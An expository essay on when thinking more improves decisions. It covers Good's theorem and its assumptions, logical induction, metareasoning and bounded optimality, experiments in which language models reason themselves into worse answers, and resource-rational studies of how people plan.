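Thinking can make a decision worse even if the agent's present estimate equals the average of its later ones, as the argument's most harmless-looking step assumes. Suppose an agent "thinks" about B by unknowingly tossing a coin in its head. After heads it believes that B is worth 1, and after tails that B is worth 0. Its later estimates average 0.5, as required, and the formula gives an expected payoff of 0.8 from thinking. But B is still worth 0.5 on average whichever way the coin lands. The agent takes B half the time and A the other half, so it gets 0.55 on average, less than the 0.6 it would have got by taking A without thinking.

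So the averages have to match, and the later estimates must also deserve the agent's trust. Skyrms states the requirement as condition M. If Pr is the agent's present probability and Pr′ its later one, then for any claim q,

Pr(q | Pr′(q) = x) = x

Under M, in the cases where the agent will end up 80% sure of something, it must now consider that thing 80% likely. An agent that satisfies M regards its coming change of mind as learning. The coin-tosser violates M, because its later certainty that B is good is no evidence about B.

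The proof also requires the agent to choose the option that looks best afterwards, and to expect in advance that it will. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option available.

Finally, thinking must affect the outcome only through the choice. This condition fails in an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He makes sure that it's dry by lighting it, which uses up the match before it's needed.

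Whether an agent refuses free information also depends on how it calculates expected utility. It may refuse under evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an evidential agent takes only the opaque box and expects $900,000.

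Suppose this agent can look inside for free before choosing. After looking, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, because doing so would gain it an extra $1,000. If the predictor is just as accurate about people who look, the agent expects only $101,000 if it looks, so it declines. Causal decision theory, which rates actions by their effects, avoids this result, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds under that theory.

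### Reasoners who have not worked everything out

The theorem holds only trivially for deduction by an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who has nothing to learn from it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

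Suppose that option B pays 1 if that digit is even and 0 if it is odd. The perfect Bayesian already knows whether it is even, so calculating the digit has a gross value of zero. A person who gives each answer a probability of 0.5 would gain 0.2 by calculating it. But that person is breaking a law of probability, and Good's proof relies on those laws, so it doesn't cover the reasoners who could benefit from deduction.

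Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought alone, and Skyrms extends the theorem to such probabilities. The argument doesn't need to describe what happens when someone thinks, which may involve only a sudden insight and no new observation. Given condition M, the present probability equals the average of the later ones. Because Ramsey's line bends upward, the full inequality then follows.

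However, M is now an extra premise. When a Bayesian learns from an observation, M follows from the updating rule, but nothing about thinking guarantees it. A rational agent arguably ought to satisfy M, because if it doesn't, someone who knows no more than the agent can offer it bets today and tomorrow, each of which it will accept, that together lose it money whatever happens. But this doesn't show that any particular mind does satisfy M.

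The philosopher Ian Hacking, also in 1967, dealt with a different part of the problem. As Garrabrant and colleagues describe his approach, a reasoner's probabilities need not respect a logical implication until the reasoner has proved it. This lets someone be unsure about a digit of π, so calculating it can have value. But the approach leaves open what probability the digit should have before the calculation, so it cannot ensure that this probability matches the average of those after it.

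Logical induction goes further. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. They require that no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, and they give an algorithm that meets the requirement. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7. It also learns to satisfy

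Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

where φₙ is the nth statement in an efficiently generated list, n is the present day, f(n) is a later day, and the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. A second result resembles condition M. Told that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, the reasoner already considers it at least about 95% likely. It rightly makes an exception for a statement such as "my later self will give this statement a probability below 50%", whose truth depends on the later belief.

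This restores the missing premise, but only in the long run. The proofs give only weak limits on how long the gap takes to close, so an agent with one decision to make on day 40 has no guarantee that the gap will have closed by then. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that the algorithm wastes computing power and doesn't decide what to think about.

### Predictable mistakes

Ulysses expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe. Skyrms uses this as the standard example of a violation of M, because Ulysses' later confidence would not be evidence about the rocks. Ulysses arranged not to hear the song, and to be unable to act on it if he did.

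A milder case is an agent that, after long thought, rates option B at 0.9 whatever the facts. It then takes B, which is worth 0.5 on average, and loses 0.1 compared with taking A at once. But an agent that remembered this bias could think as long as it liked, discount the conclusion, take A and lose nothing. If thinking uses no time or other resources, it does harm only when the agent both has a bias and fails to correct for it.

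He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for such biases in six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast events, judged opinions posted on a forum for changing people's minds, and decided whether a conference should accept papers. A separate model read the reasoning and scored the belief it expressed, from 0 to 1, at each stage. The group then fitted the line

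Δb = β₁b + β₀ + ε

where b is the earlier belief, Δb is the change, and ε is the error. If nobody can predict a reasoner's updates from its starting point, β₁ should be about zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, so the models tended to drift further towards whatever they already leaned to. It averaged 0.037 per step in forecasting and 0.103 on the forum opinions.

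A model that starts out underconfident and correctly becomes more confident would also produce a positive β₁, so a positive value doesn't by itself show that thinking did harm. Stronger evidence is that forecasts were less accurate in setups where β₁ was further from zero. At zero, they were slightly more accurate than answering 50% to every question, and at 0.04 they were slightly less accurate. This is a correlation across setups, and the models are now old, but it suggests that some of the drift was error.

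### When deliberation changes the situation

Other people may react when they see someone thinking. An employer may withdraw a job offer if the applicant asks for a week to consider it, and a friend who pauses before promising help may seem less of a friend.

Suppose the person offering option A resents hesitation and cuts its value from 0.6 to 0.3 if the agent stops to think. With the 80% verdict, the agent takes B half the time, at an expected value of 0.8, and otherwise takes A at 0.3. It gets 0.55 on average, less than the 0.6 it would have got by accepting A at once. The theorem still holds if we count the damage, 0.15 on average, as part of the cost. The gross value is then still 0.10, and the VOC is −0.05. But this cost has nothing to do with time or energy, and a faster computer would not reduce it unless it also hid the hesitation.

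Prediction can cause trouble even when nobody observes the agent's thinking. In an example from Skyrms, a demon has put money under whichever of two boxes it expected the agent not to take, $1,000 if that is the left box and $1,100 if it is the right. An agent inclined to take the right box treats this inclination as evidence that the money is under the left one. It then leans left, which is evidence that the money is under the right one, and so on. If the agent never settles, it gets nothing, so it may do better to take a box at once. Skyrms explains that the deliberation was not free, because it carried a risk of ending without a choice.

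The same flaw can appear without a demon. If free information never ran out and the decision could always wait, an agent that applied Good's theorem one step at a time would never act. The theorem compares choosing now with thinking and then choosing, so it does not cover a policy of always thinking again. An agent therefore has to evaluate a whole strategy of deliberation, including how it ends.

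### Language models that do worse with more computation

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, measured the gross value of computation directly. They used three small language models as agents in six environments, among them web shopping, programming and questions that need evidence from several documents. At any step the agent could take its own first choice of action or run an "optimizer", which typically simulated several actions and picked one. To see which was better, the group copied the environment at that step, tried both actions and compared how things turned out. In their notation the value is

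U = E[R | optimizer's action] − E[R | agent's own action]

where R is the return from the episode. They counted computing costs separately, so a negative U means that the thinking itself led to a worse action.

The optimizer often helped a lot. On the multi-document questions, the model Qwen3-4B succeeded 49.0% of the time alone and 97.0% with the optimizer running at every step. But on Plancraft, a planning task, the same model succeeded 29.8% of the time alone and only 16.3% under a method that gave it a fixed budget of extra computation. Li and colleagues trained their own rule to run the optimizer only where it was likely to help. With that rule, the model succeeded on Plancraft 23.3% of the time, which is better than with the fixed budget but still worse than with no extra computation.

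One might expect extra computation to help most when the model is unsure. Li and colleagues measured unsureness by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. On FEVER, which involves checking claims against evidence, the correlation between entropy and U was −0.156 for one model and +0.428 for another. To explain this, they suggest that uncertain states come in two types. In one, the agent has several workable options, and simulating them helps it choose, so U rises with entropy at some rate β. In the other, the agent lacks evidence or has misread the situation, so its simulations build on the same mistake and U falls with entropy at rate α. If a fraction p of states are of this unsuitable type, the overall relationship is roughly

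ρ ≈ β − (α + β)p

which turns negative once p exceeds β/(α + β).

A test of the explanation varied how much evidence the agent had on the multi-document questions. Supplying the right evidence in advance raised the correlation from −0.041 to 0.311, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that restricting the evidence will lower the correlation, but it rose to 0.119. The finding that extra computation sometimes does harm doesn't depend on this explanation.

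In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the extra computation was more reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces before its final answer. Some questions asked how many fruits the model had if it had an apple and an orange, and included irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The researchers either asked for more or less reasoning, or left the length to the model, sampled five answers to each question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

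When Claude Opus 4 was asked to reason more, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with the irrelevant mathematics, and to about 80% with the irrelevant code. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning in the code version. When models chose how long to reason, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, with five distractions in the question. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because a model that is already confused may write more as a result. On logic puzzles, accuracy clearly fell with length only when models set their own length. That fits the same explanation, although the researchers think models' reasoning wanders more when they choose its length.

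A task about predicting students' grades shows more clearly how longer reasoning can make a decision worse. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Gema and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, so they had to build tasks that would reveal the harm.

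Newer experiments also find some harm, though less than their headline numbers suggest. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each step of reasoning and made them answer. Some models reached the right answer, then switched to a wrong one as they kept reasoning. On a set of mathematical problems with diagrams, one model scored 26.2% with no reasoning, 52.8% with its usual reasoning and 68.5% when the experimenters stopped it at its first correct answer. Only someone who knows the answers could stop it there, and this method counts lucky guesses as correct. For a real agent, the relevant comparison is between 26.2% and 52.8%, which favours thinking.

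Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort settings in eight recent models. On computer-terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 at its "high" setting but 73 at "xhigh", gaining five solutions and losing eight. But they ran each task only once per setting, and when they repeated runs on another test, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) also found lower accuracy at maximum effort for DeepSeek V4 Pro on science questions and GPT-5.2 on programming.

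In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents operating computers, higher effort helped five of ten models, made no clear difference to four and harmed one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose score fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. Its repetitive reasoning used up the 20 steps it had for acting, and it ran out of steps in 91.9% of its failures. As with the driver's missed exit, the harm came from what the thinking used up, so the result doesn't contradict the claim about gross value.

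More reasoning can also make little difference. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a visual test on which GPT-5.5's score rose from 2.4% to only 10.6% while its cost per question rose nearly a hundredfold, because the models had failed to get the right evidence from the image. By contrast, in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 became inconsistent on larger logic problems at low effort but stayed nearly perfect on them at medium and high effort.

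### Whether the theorem survives

Good's inequality is arithmetic, so an experiment can't refute it, only show that it doesn't apply to a particular agent. Li and colleagues explain clearly why it doesn't apply to theirs. In the classical theory, an agent that has run an optimizer can keep the better of the old and new actions. Their agent carries out the optimizer's action regardless, so the maximum in the inequality is gone and nothing prevents a loss. Letting the agent keep the old action would not be enough to fix this, because it would also have to recognise when the old action was better, using the same judgment that had just gone wrong. This requirement is condition M again, and it fails in the same way for a model that reasons itself from study hours to sleep.

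*Think More or Read More?* (2026), a theory of how models should use a limited number of tokens, assumes that a larger token allowance cannot hurt, because a model can always produce the same chain of reasoning it would have produced with a smaller one. A model could do this, but it has to know when to stop reasoning to benefit from it.

When the theorem's defenders blame a failure on its assumptions, their diagnosis can be tested, because repairing the faulty step should reduce the harm. Without such a test, they could explain away every failure, and a sceptic could fairly call the theorem useless. Two results support the diagnosis. When Gema and colleagues gave the models a few examples of real students with their grades, Claude Opus 4 kept relying on study hours however long it reasoned. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes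 a model that answers questions about sound, and whose accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy instead rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. A version that also penalised overthinking reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens.

An agent therefore can't conclude from Good's theorem that more thinking won't make its decisions worse on average, even when it loses nothing by taking the time to think. It needs evidence of how its later judgments have compared with its first ones on similar problems, and gathering and using that evidence also takes computation.

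## The cost of deciding what to think about

Working out what a computation is worth is itself a computation. In the A-or-B example, getting the 80% verdict on B leaves the agent 0.05 better off after deducting 0.05 for the computation. But if finding this out uses up another 0.06, the agent would have done better to take A without thinking at all. It could first check whether the calculation is worth doing, but that check uses resources too, and so does a check on the check.

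Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. Savers have to choose an amount and a way of deciding on it, and they may also need to think about which way to use. Whatever justified the second question seems to justify the third, and then a fourth. This infinite regress is a problem for the saver, who has to start somewhere, and for the theorist, who assumes that people who can't find the best action can find the best way of choosing one.

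### Following the regress to its end

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) addresses the theorist's problem. Lipman's agent gets $100 for choosing 0 and f(1) dollars for choosing 1, where f(1) is 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it isn't. The agent can read this definition but doesn't know whether the number is prime, so it is uncertain about f(1). This uncertainty gives it new options, such as testing the number on a computer. It may not know how hard the test will be, which gives it further options, such as buying a book of algorithms.

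Lipman builds the model in stages. Each stage takes the existing options, adds the agent's uncertainty about them, and then adds every way the agent has of reducing that uncertainty. The construction is complete if it reaches a fixed point, where the options already include every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about them.

An ordinary infinite sequence of stages may not reach a fixed point. For example, a procedure that computes something about stage 1, then something about stage 2, and so on, doesn't belong to any finite stage. Lipman therefore continues the construction with transfinite numbers, which extend counting past infinitely many steps. He proves that the construction always reaches a fixed point if there is some limit, possibly infinite, to how many stages a single computation can use.

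At the fixed point, the agent takes the option that it perceives as best. An economist can therefore model people, without contradiction, as limited thinkers who choose the procedure they think is best. This doesn't help the agent decide, because the theorist is the one who goes through the stages, and the proof shows that a suitable model exists without showing how to build it. Lipman also takes the agent's perceptions as given, and they may be badly wrong. Even at the fixed point, no procedure can remove the agent's uncertainty about that procedure.

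Thorstad objects that higher stages increasingly stop resembling any problem a limited agent faces. The effort needed to solve each new stage rises quickly, while the benefit soon shrinks.

Most economic models that include the cost of deliberation cover two problems, finding the best decision and choosing how much effort to spend approximating it, but leave out the cost of solving the second. William Baumol and Richard Quandt called the result an "optimally imperfect decision" in 1964. The omission makes the models usable, but it is a logical gap because the second problem is often harder than the first. Experience might close the gap if people adjust their effort over many similar decisions until they find the right amount. For that to work, the decisions have to stay hard enough to need thought, the right amount has to stay about the same, and people have to settle on it.

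### Dividing time between planning and doing

An agent can also cap the regress with a calculation so cheap that its cost hardly matters. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, split the total time spent on a problem into three parts:

t = t_e + t_m + t_mm

Here t_e is the time spent working on the problem, t_m is the time spent planning how to work on it, and t_mm is the time spent deciding how to divide the remaining time between the two. They keep t_mm small and constant by deriving a formula for the division in advance, so the agent only has to put in a few numbers.

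In their simplest case there is no planning, and the agent only decides when to stop. The quality of its answer approaches 1 at a rate k, and each second of delay costs c, so the result is worth

1 − e^(−k·t_e) − c(t_e + t_mm)

The agent should stop when another second of work would improve the answer by no more than c, the value lost per second of delay. This happens at t_e = ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1, c = 0.04 and t_mm = 0.01 seconds, the agent should work for 9.16 seconds, and the result is worth 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, it should work for only 2.23 seconds, and the result is worth 0.02. If c is as large as k, the agent should not start.

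Planning can make the later work faster, for instance by putting the problem into a form that is easier to solve. In one of Horvitz and Breese's models, the rate of work rises steadily with planning time, K = k₀ + l·t_m, and the quality of the answer is

1 − 1/(Kᵇ·t_eᵃ)

where a and b set how strongly quality depends on working time and on the rate of work. The agent should keep planning until a further second of planning is worth no more than a further second of work. This gives t_e = (a/b)(k₀/l + t_m).

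For example, let a, b, k₀ and l all equal 1, and ignore the tiny t_mm. The best planning time is then the cube root of 1/c, minus 1, and the agent should work for one second longer than it plans.

| Cost per second | Planning time | Working time | Value with planning | Value without planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 | 10 | 0.971 | 0.937 |
| 0.008 | 4 | 5 | 0.888 | 0.821 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.293 |

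As the penalty for delay rises, the agent should cut its planning time faster than its working time, so that planning falls from nearly half of the total time to a third. The right amount of planning also depends on how good the agent already is. If it could work at a rate of 10 without planning, it should not plan at all when the penalty is 0.001 per second, because the gain from planning would be smaller than the penalty for the time it took.

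The regress ends here because someone has already done the mathematics and the agent knows k₀, l and c. Horvitz and Breese planned to measure such constants on real problems. If the constants are wrong, the agent will divide its time badly, and if it tries to improve them as it works, it must again decide how much effort to spend on that.

### Learning the policy beforehand

Bayesian metalevel policy search, which *Learning to select computations* introduces, also moves most of the effort to before the agent has to decide, but it learns from practice instead of relying on a formula for how fast answers improve. It starts from two limits on the gross value of a computation, counting whatever later computations may add to it. This value is at least the myopic value, which is the gain from running the computation and then acting. It is at most the value of perfect information. Both limits are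 much easier to calculate than the value itself, and the method estimates the value by mixing them:

VOC ≈ w₁ × (myopic value) + w₂ × (value of perfect information) + w₃ × (value of perfect information about the relevant part) − w₄ × (cost)

The third term is included because the value of perfect information about everything can be far higher than the value of a single computation. If a computation concerns one city out of thirty, the third term counts only what the agent would gain by knowing everything about that city. The first three weights add up to 1, and w₄ is at least 1 to allow for the cost of later computations.

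The method tries different weights on simulated problems and keeps those that give the best results after costs. In a real decision, the agent only has to calculate the terms, run the computation with the highest estimate, and stop when no estimate is above zero.

The 60% verdicts on B show why a mixture can work. The myopic policy never gets one, because a single verdict has a myopic value of zero. If the agent puts a weight of 0.06 on perfect information (worth 0.2), 0.94 on the myopic value and 1 on the cost of 0.01, it estimates the net value of the first verdict as 0.06 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.002, so it starts thinking. After one unfavourable verdict, perfect information is worth only 0.16, the estimate falls just below zero, and the agent takes A. If favourable verdicts outnumber unfavourable ones by three, it stops and takes B. This is the best policy for the example, with a net gain of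 about 0.017. A set of weights can be right often enough to be useful, though no single set will be right in every state of every problem.

The researchers tested the method on three kinds of problem:

- *When to stop.* The agent had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, after up to 29 pieces of evidence. The learned policy came within 5.2% of the best possible result at every cost they tried. It beat the myopic policy by 20% on average.
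- *What to think about.* The agent chose among two to five options with unknown success rates. The learned policy scored 0.654, against 0.660 for the best policy, 0.656 for the blinkered policy and 0.60 for the myopic one. Always thinking as long as possible scored 0.20. A general-purpose deep-learning method scored 0.58, although it had over five times as much practice.
- *How to plan.* The agent chose a path through a branching tree and could pay to reveal the reward at any point. On small trees, the learned policy reached 98.4% of the best possible score. On larger ones, calculating the best policy would have taken more than six hours. Averaged over trees of all sizes, the learned policy beat a version of the blinkered policy adapted to trees, by 0.392 to 0.368 per step.

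These scores leave out the time the policy takes to run, but a fourth test included it. In this test, a tornado is approaching, and an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits. The manager has one supercomputer, which takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours to run each simulation of a single city. The learned policy took 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose the next simulation. The researchers counted each choice as 3.6 seconds, which still reduced the number of simulations in the whole day by at most one. The policy did better than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities, however long each simulation took.

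An even spread is a weak baseline, and the researchers did not count the time spent learning the weights. They suggest using the method when the same kind of decision comes up often enough for the benefits to make up for the learning, and when each computation uses far more resources than choosing it. The method also needs an accurate model of what the agent's own computations do, and the time needed to calculate the exact value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

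### Judging the whole program

Both of these answers still try to justify individual steps of thinking, either by formula or by estimate. Russell and Subramanian drop that aim. Their standard, bounded optimality, compares complete programs:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

V(l, M, E) is the average utility of running program l on machine M across the environments in E, weighted by their probabilities. "Argmax" means the program with the highest V. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs such a program.

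They illustrate this with tournament chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That is about 67 million bits, so the memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score against the given opponents under the given clock. If that program spends time on metareasoning, its score already reflects that time. No other program on that machine does better, so its way of allocating thought needs no further justification and there is no regress.

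In simple settings they could prove which program is best. Suppose an agent has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent knows it has 6 seconds, the best program runs only the second procedure. If it knows it has 8 seconds, the best program runs only the third. If each second instead reduces the answer's value by a fixed amount, the best program again runs a single procedure, the one whose answer is worth the most after that reduction. None of these programs computes whether to think further.

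If the agent doesn't know its deadline, it may do better by running a fixed series of procedures, from quick and rough to slow and accurate, so it has some answer ready whenever time runs out. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads addresses on letters and must finish each letter before the next one arrives. When letters arrived about six times a minute, the best series of neural networks performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

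Russell and Subramanian don't claim to be able to find the best program for anything as complicated as chess. They therefore define a looser standard, under which a program is good enough if it would do as well as any other on hard problems when given a machine faster by some fixed factor. A program can meet this standard without being designed for a particular deadline. It runs procedures suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, and gives its best answer when time runs out. If each procedure is the best for its own deadline, a machine four times as fast is enough.

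Bounded optimality thus moves the work of choosing how to think from the agent to the designer or learning process that produces the program. It is also a standard for the program, not for each of the program's actions. Thorstad describes a traveller who books the first hotel that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference and meets a few other standards. This may be a sensible way to choose, but it can lead the traveller to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then pay almost $150 for a mediocre one. Many theorists say that the booking is rational because the method was. Thorstad thinks this misses a real distinction, and that we should assess actions separately from the deliberation behind them. Bounded optimality is compatible with that view, since the best available program can still make a bad booking.

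### When controlling thought pays

An agent that thinks for a fixed time, or not at all, avoids the cost of metareasoning. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues studied how much such an agent misses. They proved that finding the best way to alternate between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself, so the extra work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This result has limited practical use because their construction may have to run the planner to the end to find out when it should have stopped, and the agent must still decide how much time to spend on the extra work.

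The metareasoning gap is the expected cost of following the agent's initial policy, divided by the expected cost under the best possible metareasoning. A gap of 1 means that metareasoning cannot help. When the best metareasoning can't be calculated, dividing instead by the cost of the best policy for an agent that plans for free gives an upper limit on the gap.

They then tested a quick, myopic way to estimate whether to think again. The test used a 100-by-100 grid where winds push the agent around on its way to a goal.

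| What thinking does | Cost of initial policy | Cost of best policy | Upper limit on gap | Result of the quick method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays put; cost of thinking varied | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 | Beat every simple rule |
| Agent stays put; cost of acting varied | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 | Beat every simple rule |
| Agent stays put; thinking and acting very costly at the start | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 | Large gain |
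| Wind carries the agent, mostly away from the goal | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 | Little gain |
| The same, with an extra wind that helps it recover | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 | Much better than without the extra wind |

The simple rules included thinking for a fixed number of rounds at the start and thinking with a fixed probability at each step. They did well only with the right settings, which differed between worlds, whereas the quick method needed no tuning. In the third of these worlds, an agent using the quick method thought for one round at the start, then moved to a place where thinking carried a smaller penalty before thinking again.

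In the fourth world, the agent did almost as well as possible by thinking for one to three rounds and then acting. With the quick method, the agent sometimes let the wind carry it into unfamiliar squares, where it had to think again and drifted further. The fifth world has a smaller gap, but the method did better there because mistakes were easier to undo. Lin and colleagues conclude that the gap at the starting point is an imperfect guide, since thinking may become more useful later. They also tried looking several rounds of thinking ahead, which in principle corrects the myopic method's tendency to stop too early, but this performed poorly because the errors in each prediction fed into the next.

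### Thinking well without valuing thought

A bounded-optimal agent need not contain any estimate of what thinking is worth. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent first by its behaviour and leave open whether any thinking lies behind it. The utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the agent may or may not have a copy. For a letter sorter with a known deadline, the best program runs the same network on every letter. On a processor twice as fast, that program would finish early and wait. A different program would then be best, but the existing one has no procedure for finding it or for acquiring the faster processor.

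So when thinking more would serve an agent's goal, a program that does so would score higher, but the agent may still have no drive to think more. In an environment where chances to gain computing power come up often and improve the score, the best program will take them, whether by calculating their value or out of habit. But a habit that suits one environment may miss such chances in another, or take them where they don't help. To predict whether an agent will try to think more, one has to know its goal, how its program came about, and in what conditions.

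## How people ration their thinking

People are a good test of how closely a real mind follows the theory, because evolution, upbringing and practice have shaped how they think, and experimenters can observe the result. Resource rationality is the view that human minds make the best use of their limited time and computing power. It is bounded optimality applied to the brain, with the ways of thinking a human brain could carry out in place of the programs a machine could run.

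Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this view into a method for explaining how people think. They score a way of thinking h, which may be a simple rule of thumb, by the formula

score(h) = E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

Here u(result) is the utility of the decision or judgment that h leads to, t is the time h takes, ρ is the mental resources it ties up, and λ is the utility a unit of those resources could have produced elsewhere in a unit of time. The best way of thinking is the one with the highest score among those the brain can execute. Lieder and Griffiths think that for most decisions evolution, learning and childhood development have already found a good method, so the person can use that. They don't suppose that people calculate the scores themselves.

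A resource-rational analysis has five steps:

1. Describe the task and what would count as solving it.
2. List the mental operations people might use, what each one costs, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
3. Work out which way of using those operations gives the best balance between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare the prediction with what people do.
5. If the two differ, revise the account of the task or of the mind and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

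Suppose a shopper faces a long row of offers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and must look at an offer before taking it. Each look costs 2. If the best offer so far is worth z, the next look brings an average gain of (100 − z)²/200, which falls to 2 when z reaches 80. The shopper should therefore take the first offer worth at least 80. If a look costs 8, the standard drops to 60. This is Herbert Simon's satisficing, except that the standard follows from the cost of looking. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 proof that satisficing with an adjustable standard is the best strategy for certain problems of this kind.

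The comparison in step 4 can show that people think too much. In a common laboratory task, people watch a cloud of moving dots, decide whether more are going left or right, and try to score as many points per second as they can. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more evidence before answering than would maximise that rate.

They also say it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are", and they present the analysis as a tool for building models. Such a model can predict behaviour well in one task without showing that the mind as a whole is near optimal.

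### Planning a route when each look takes time

The two psychologists and five colleagues later used the method to study planning, in four online experiments published in 2022. In the first, 95 people moved a cartoon spider across a web. Each place was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability, and the players had to choose a route of three moves. The values were hidden at first. A player could reveal one by clicking on it, but had to wait three seconds before clicking again. Players could click only on places next to the start or next to a place already revealed. They earned one US cent for every two points.

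The clicks represented steps of thought. The researchers could infer little about a player's planning from the final route alone, because the web has only eight routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks. They recorded the clicks so that they could compare each player with the best policy for the corresponding metalevel decision process, in which every click has a fixed cost.

The players came fairly close to the best policy, earning 0.92 points per round less than it would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have. On this web, the best policy is mostly to investigate whichever route currently looks best. The players did this with 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking.

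People were less good at knowing when to stop. The best policy stops mainly when the leading route is well ahead of the runner-up. People also took that lead into account, but it influenced their stopping only about a third as much as it influenced the policy's.

The best policy predicted 45 of the 95 players better than any other model did. For another 41, the best model was a simple habit of always exploring the most promising route, combined with various rules for ending the search early. That habit earns nearly as much as the best policy in the first experiment, so the experiment can't show whether people adapt their planning or merely have a good habit.

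The second experiment, with 298 people, addressed this by varying where large values could appear. The web now had four separate paths of five steps each. For one group, large gains and losses could occur only on the first step of each path, and players tended to check the first steps of different paths. For another, they could occur only on the last step, and players kept clicking along a single path, past small losses, to reach its end. For a third, values of every size were spread evenly, and players tended to continue along a path if its first value was good and switch if it was bad. Each group's strategy was close to the best one for its web, and a player who used the same strategy on all three webs would have done badly on at least one.

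In the third experiment, 291 people could click on any place from the outset. When the largest values lay at the ends of the routes, people usually looked there first and worked backwards. When the values were evenly spread, they explored in the order in which they would travel more often than the best policy does. They clicked on a place only after revealing the one before it 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the best policy. This habit did little harm, because a planner that only works forwards earns almost as much as the best policy on that web.

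The same habit appeared when 93 people played travel agents and typed in city names to see hotel prices. The best policy predicted their searches better than any rival only once every model included a preference for forward order. Even so, people broke the order in 7.2% of their searches, more often when they had more to gain from it.

In seven of the eight environments across the four experiments, the best policy predicted people's behavior better than combinations of known rules of thumb did. The myopic policy, which values each click as if it were the last, generally did poorly at both earning points and predicting behavior. People evidently take into account what one step of thinking may lead to, as they should under the theory.

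The experiments also made planning easier than it usually is. Revealed values stayed on the screen, the problems were small, and players learned the possible values beforehand and saw their score after every round. Someone planning a career has none of this help. The researchers say they can't yet explain how people learn to plan so well so quickly.

### Learning which way of thinking to use

One possible explanation is that people learn from experience which strategy suits which problem. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a 2017 model of this by the same two psychologists. The model treats choosing a strategy as a contextual bandit, a version of the gambler's problem in which each round comes with a clue about which slot machine is likely to pay. The strategies are the machines, and the features of the problem are the clue. A person who has tried quick guesses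 and careful comparisons on many problems learns to predict which will work better on a new problem from its features. This prediction takes little effort, so it could also avoid the regress of deciding how to decide.

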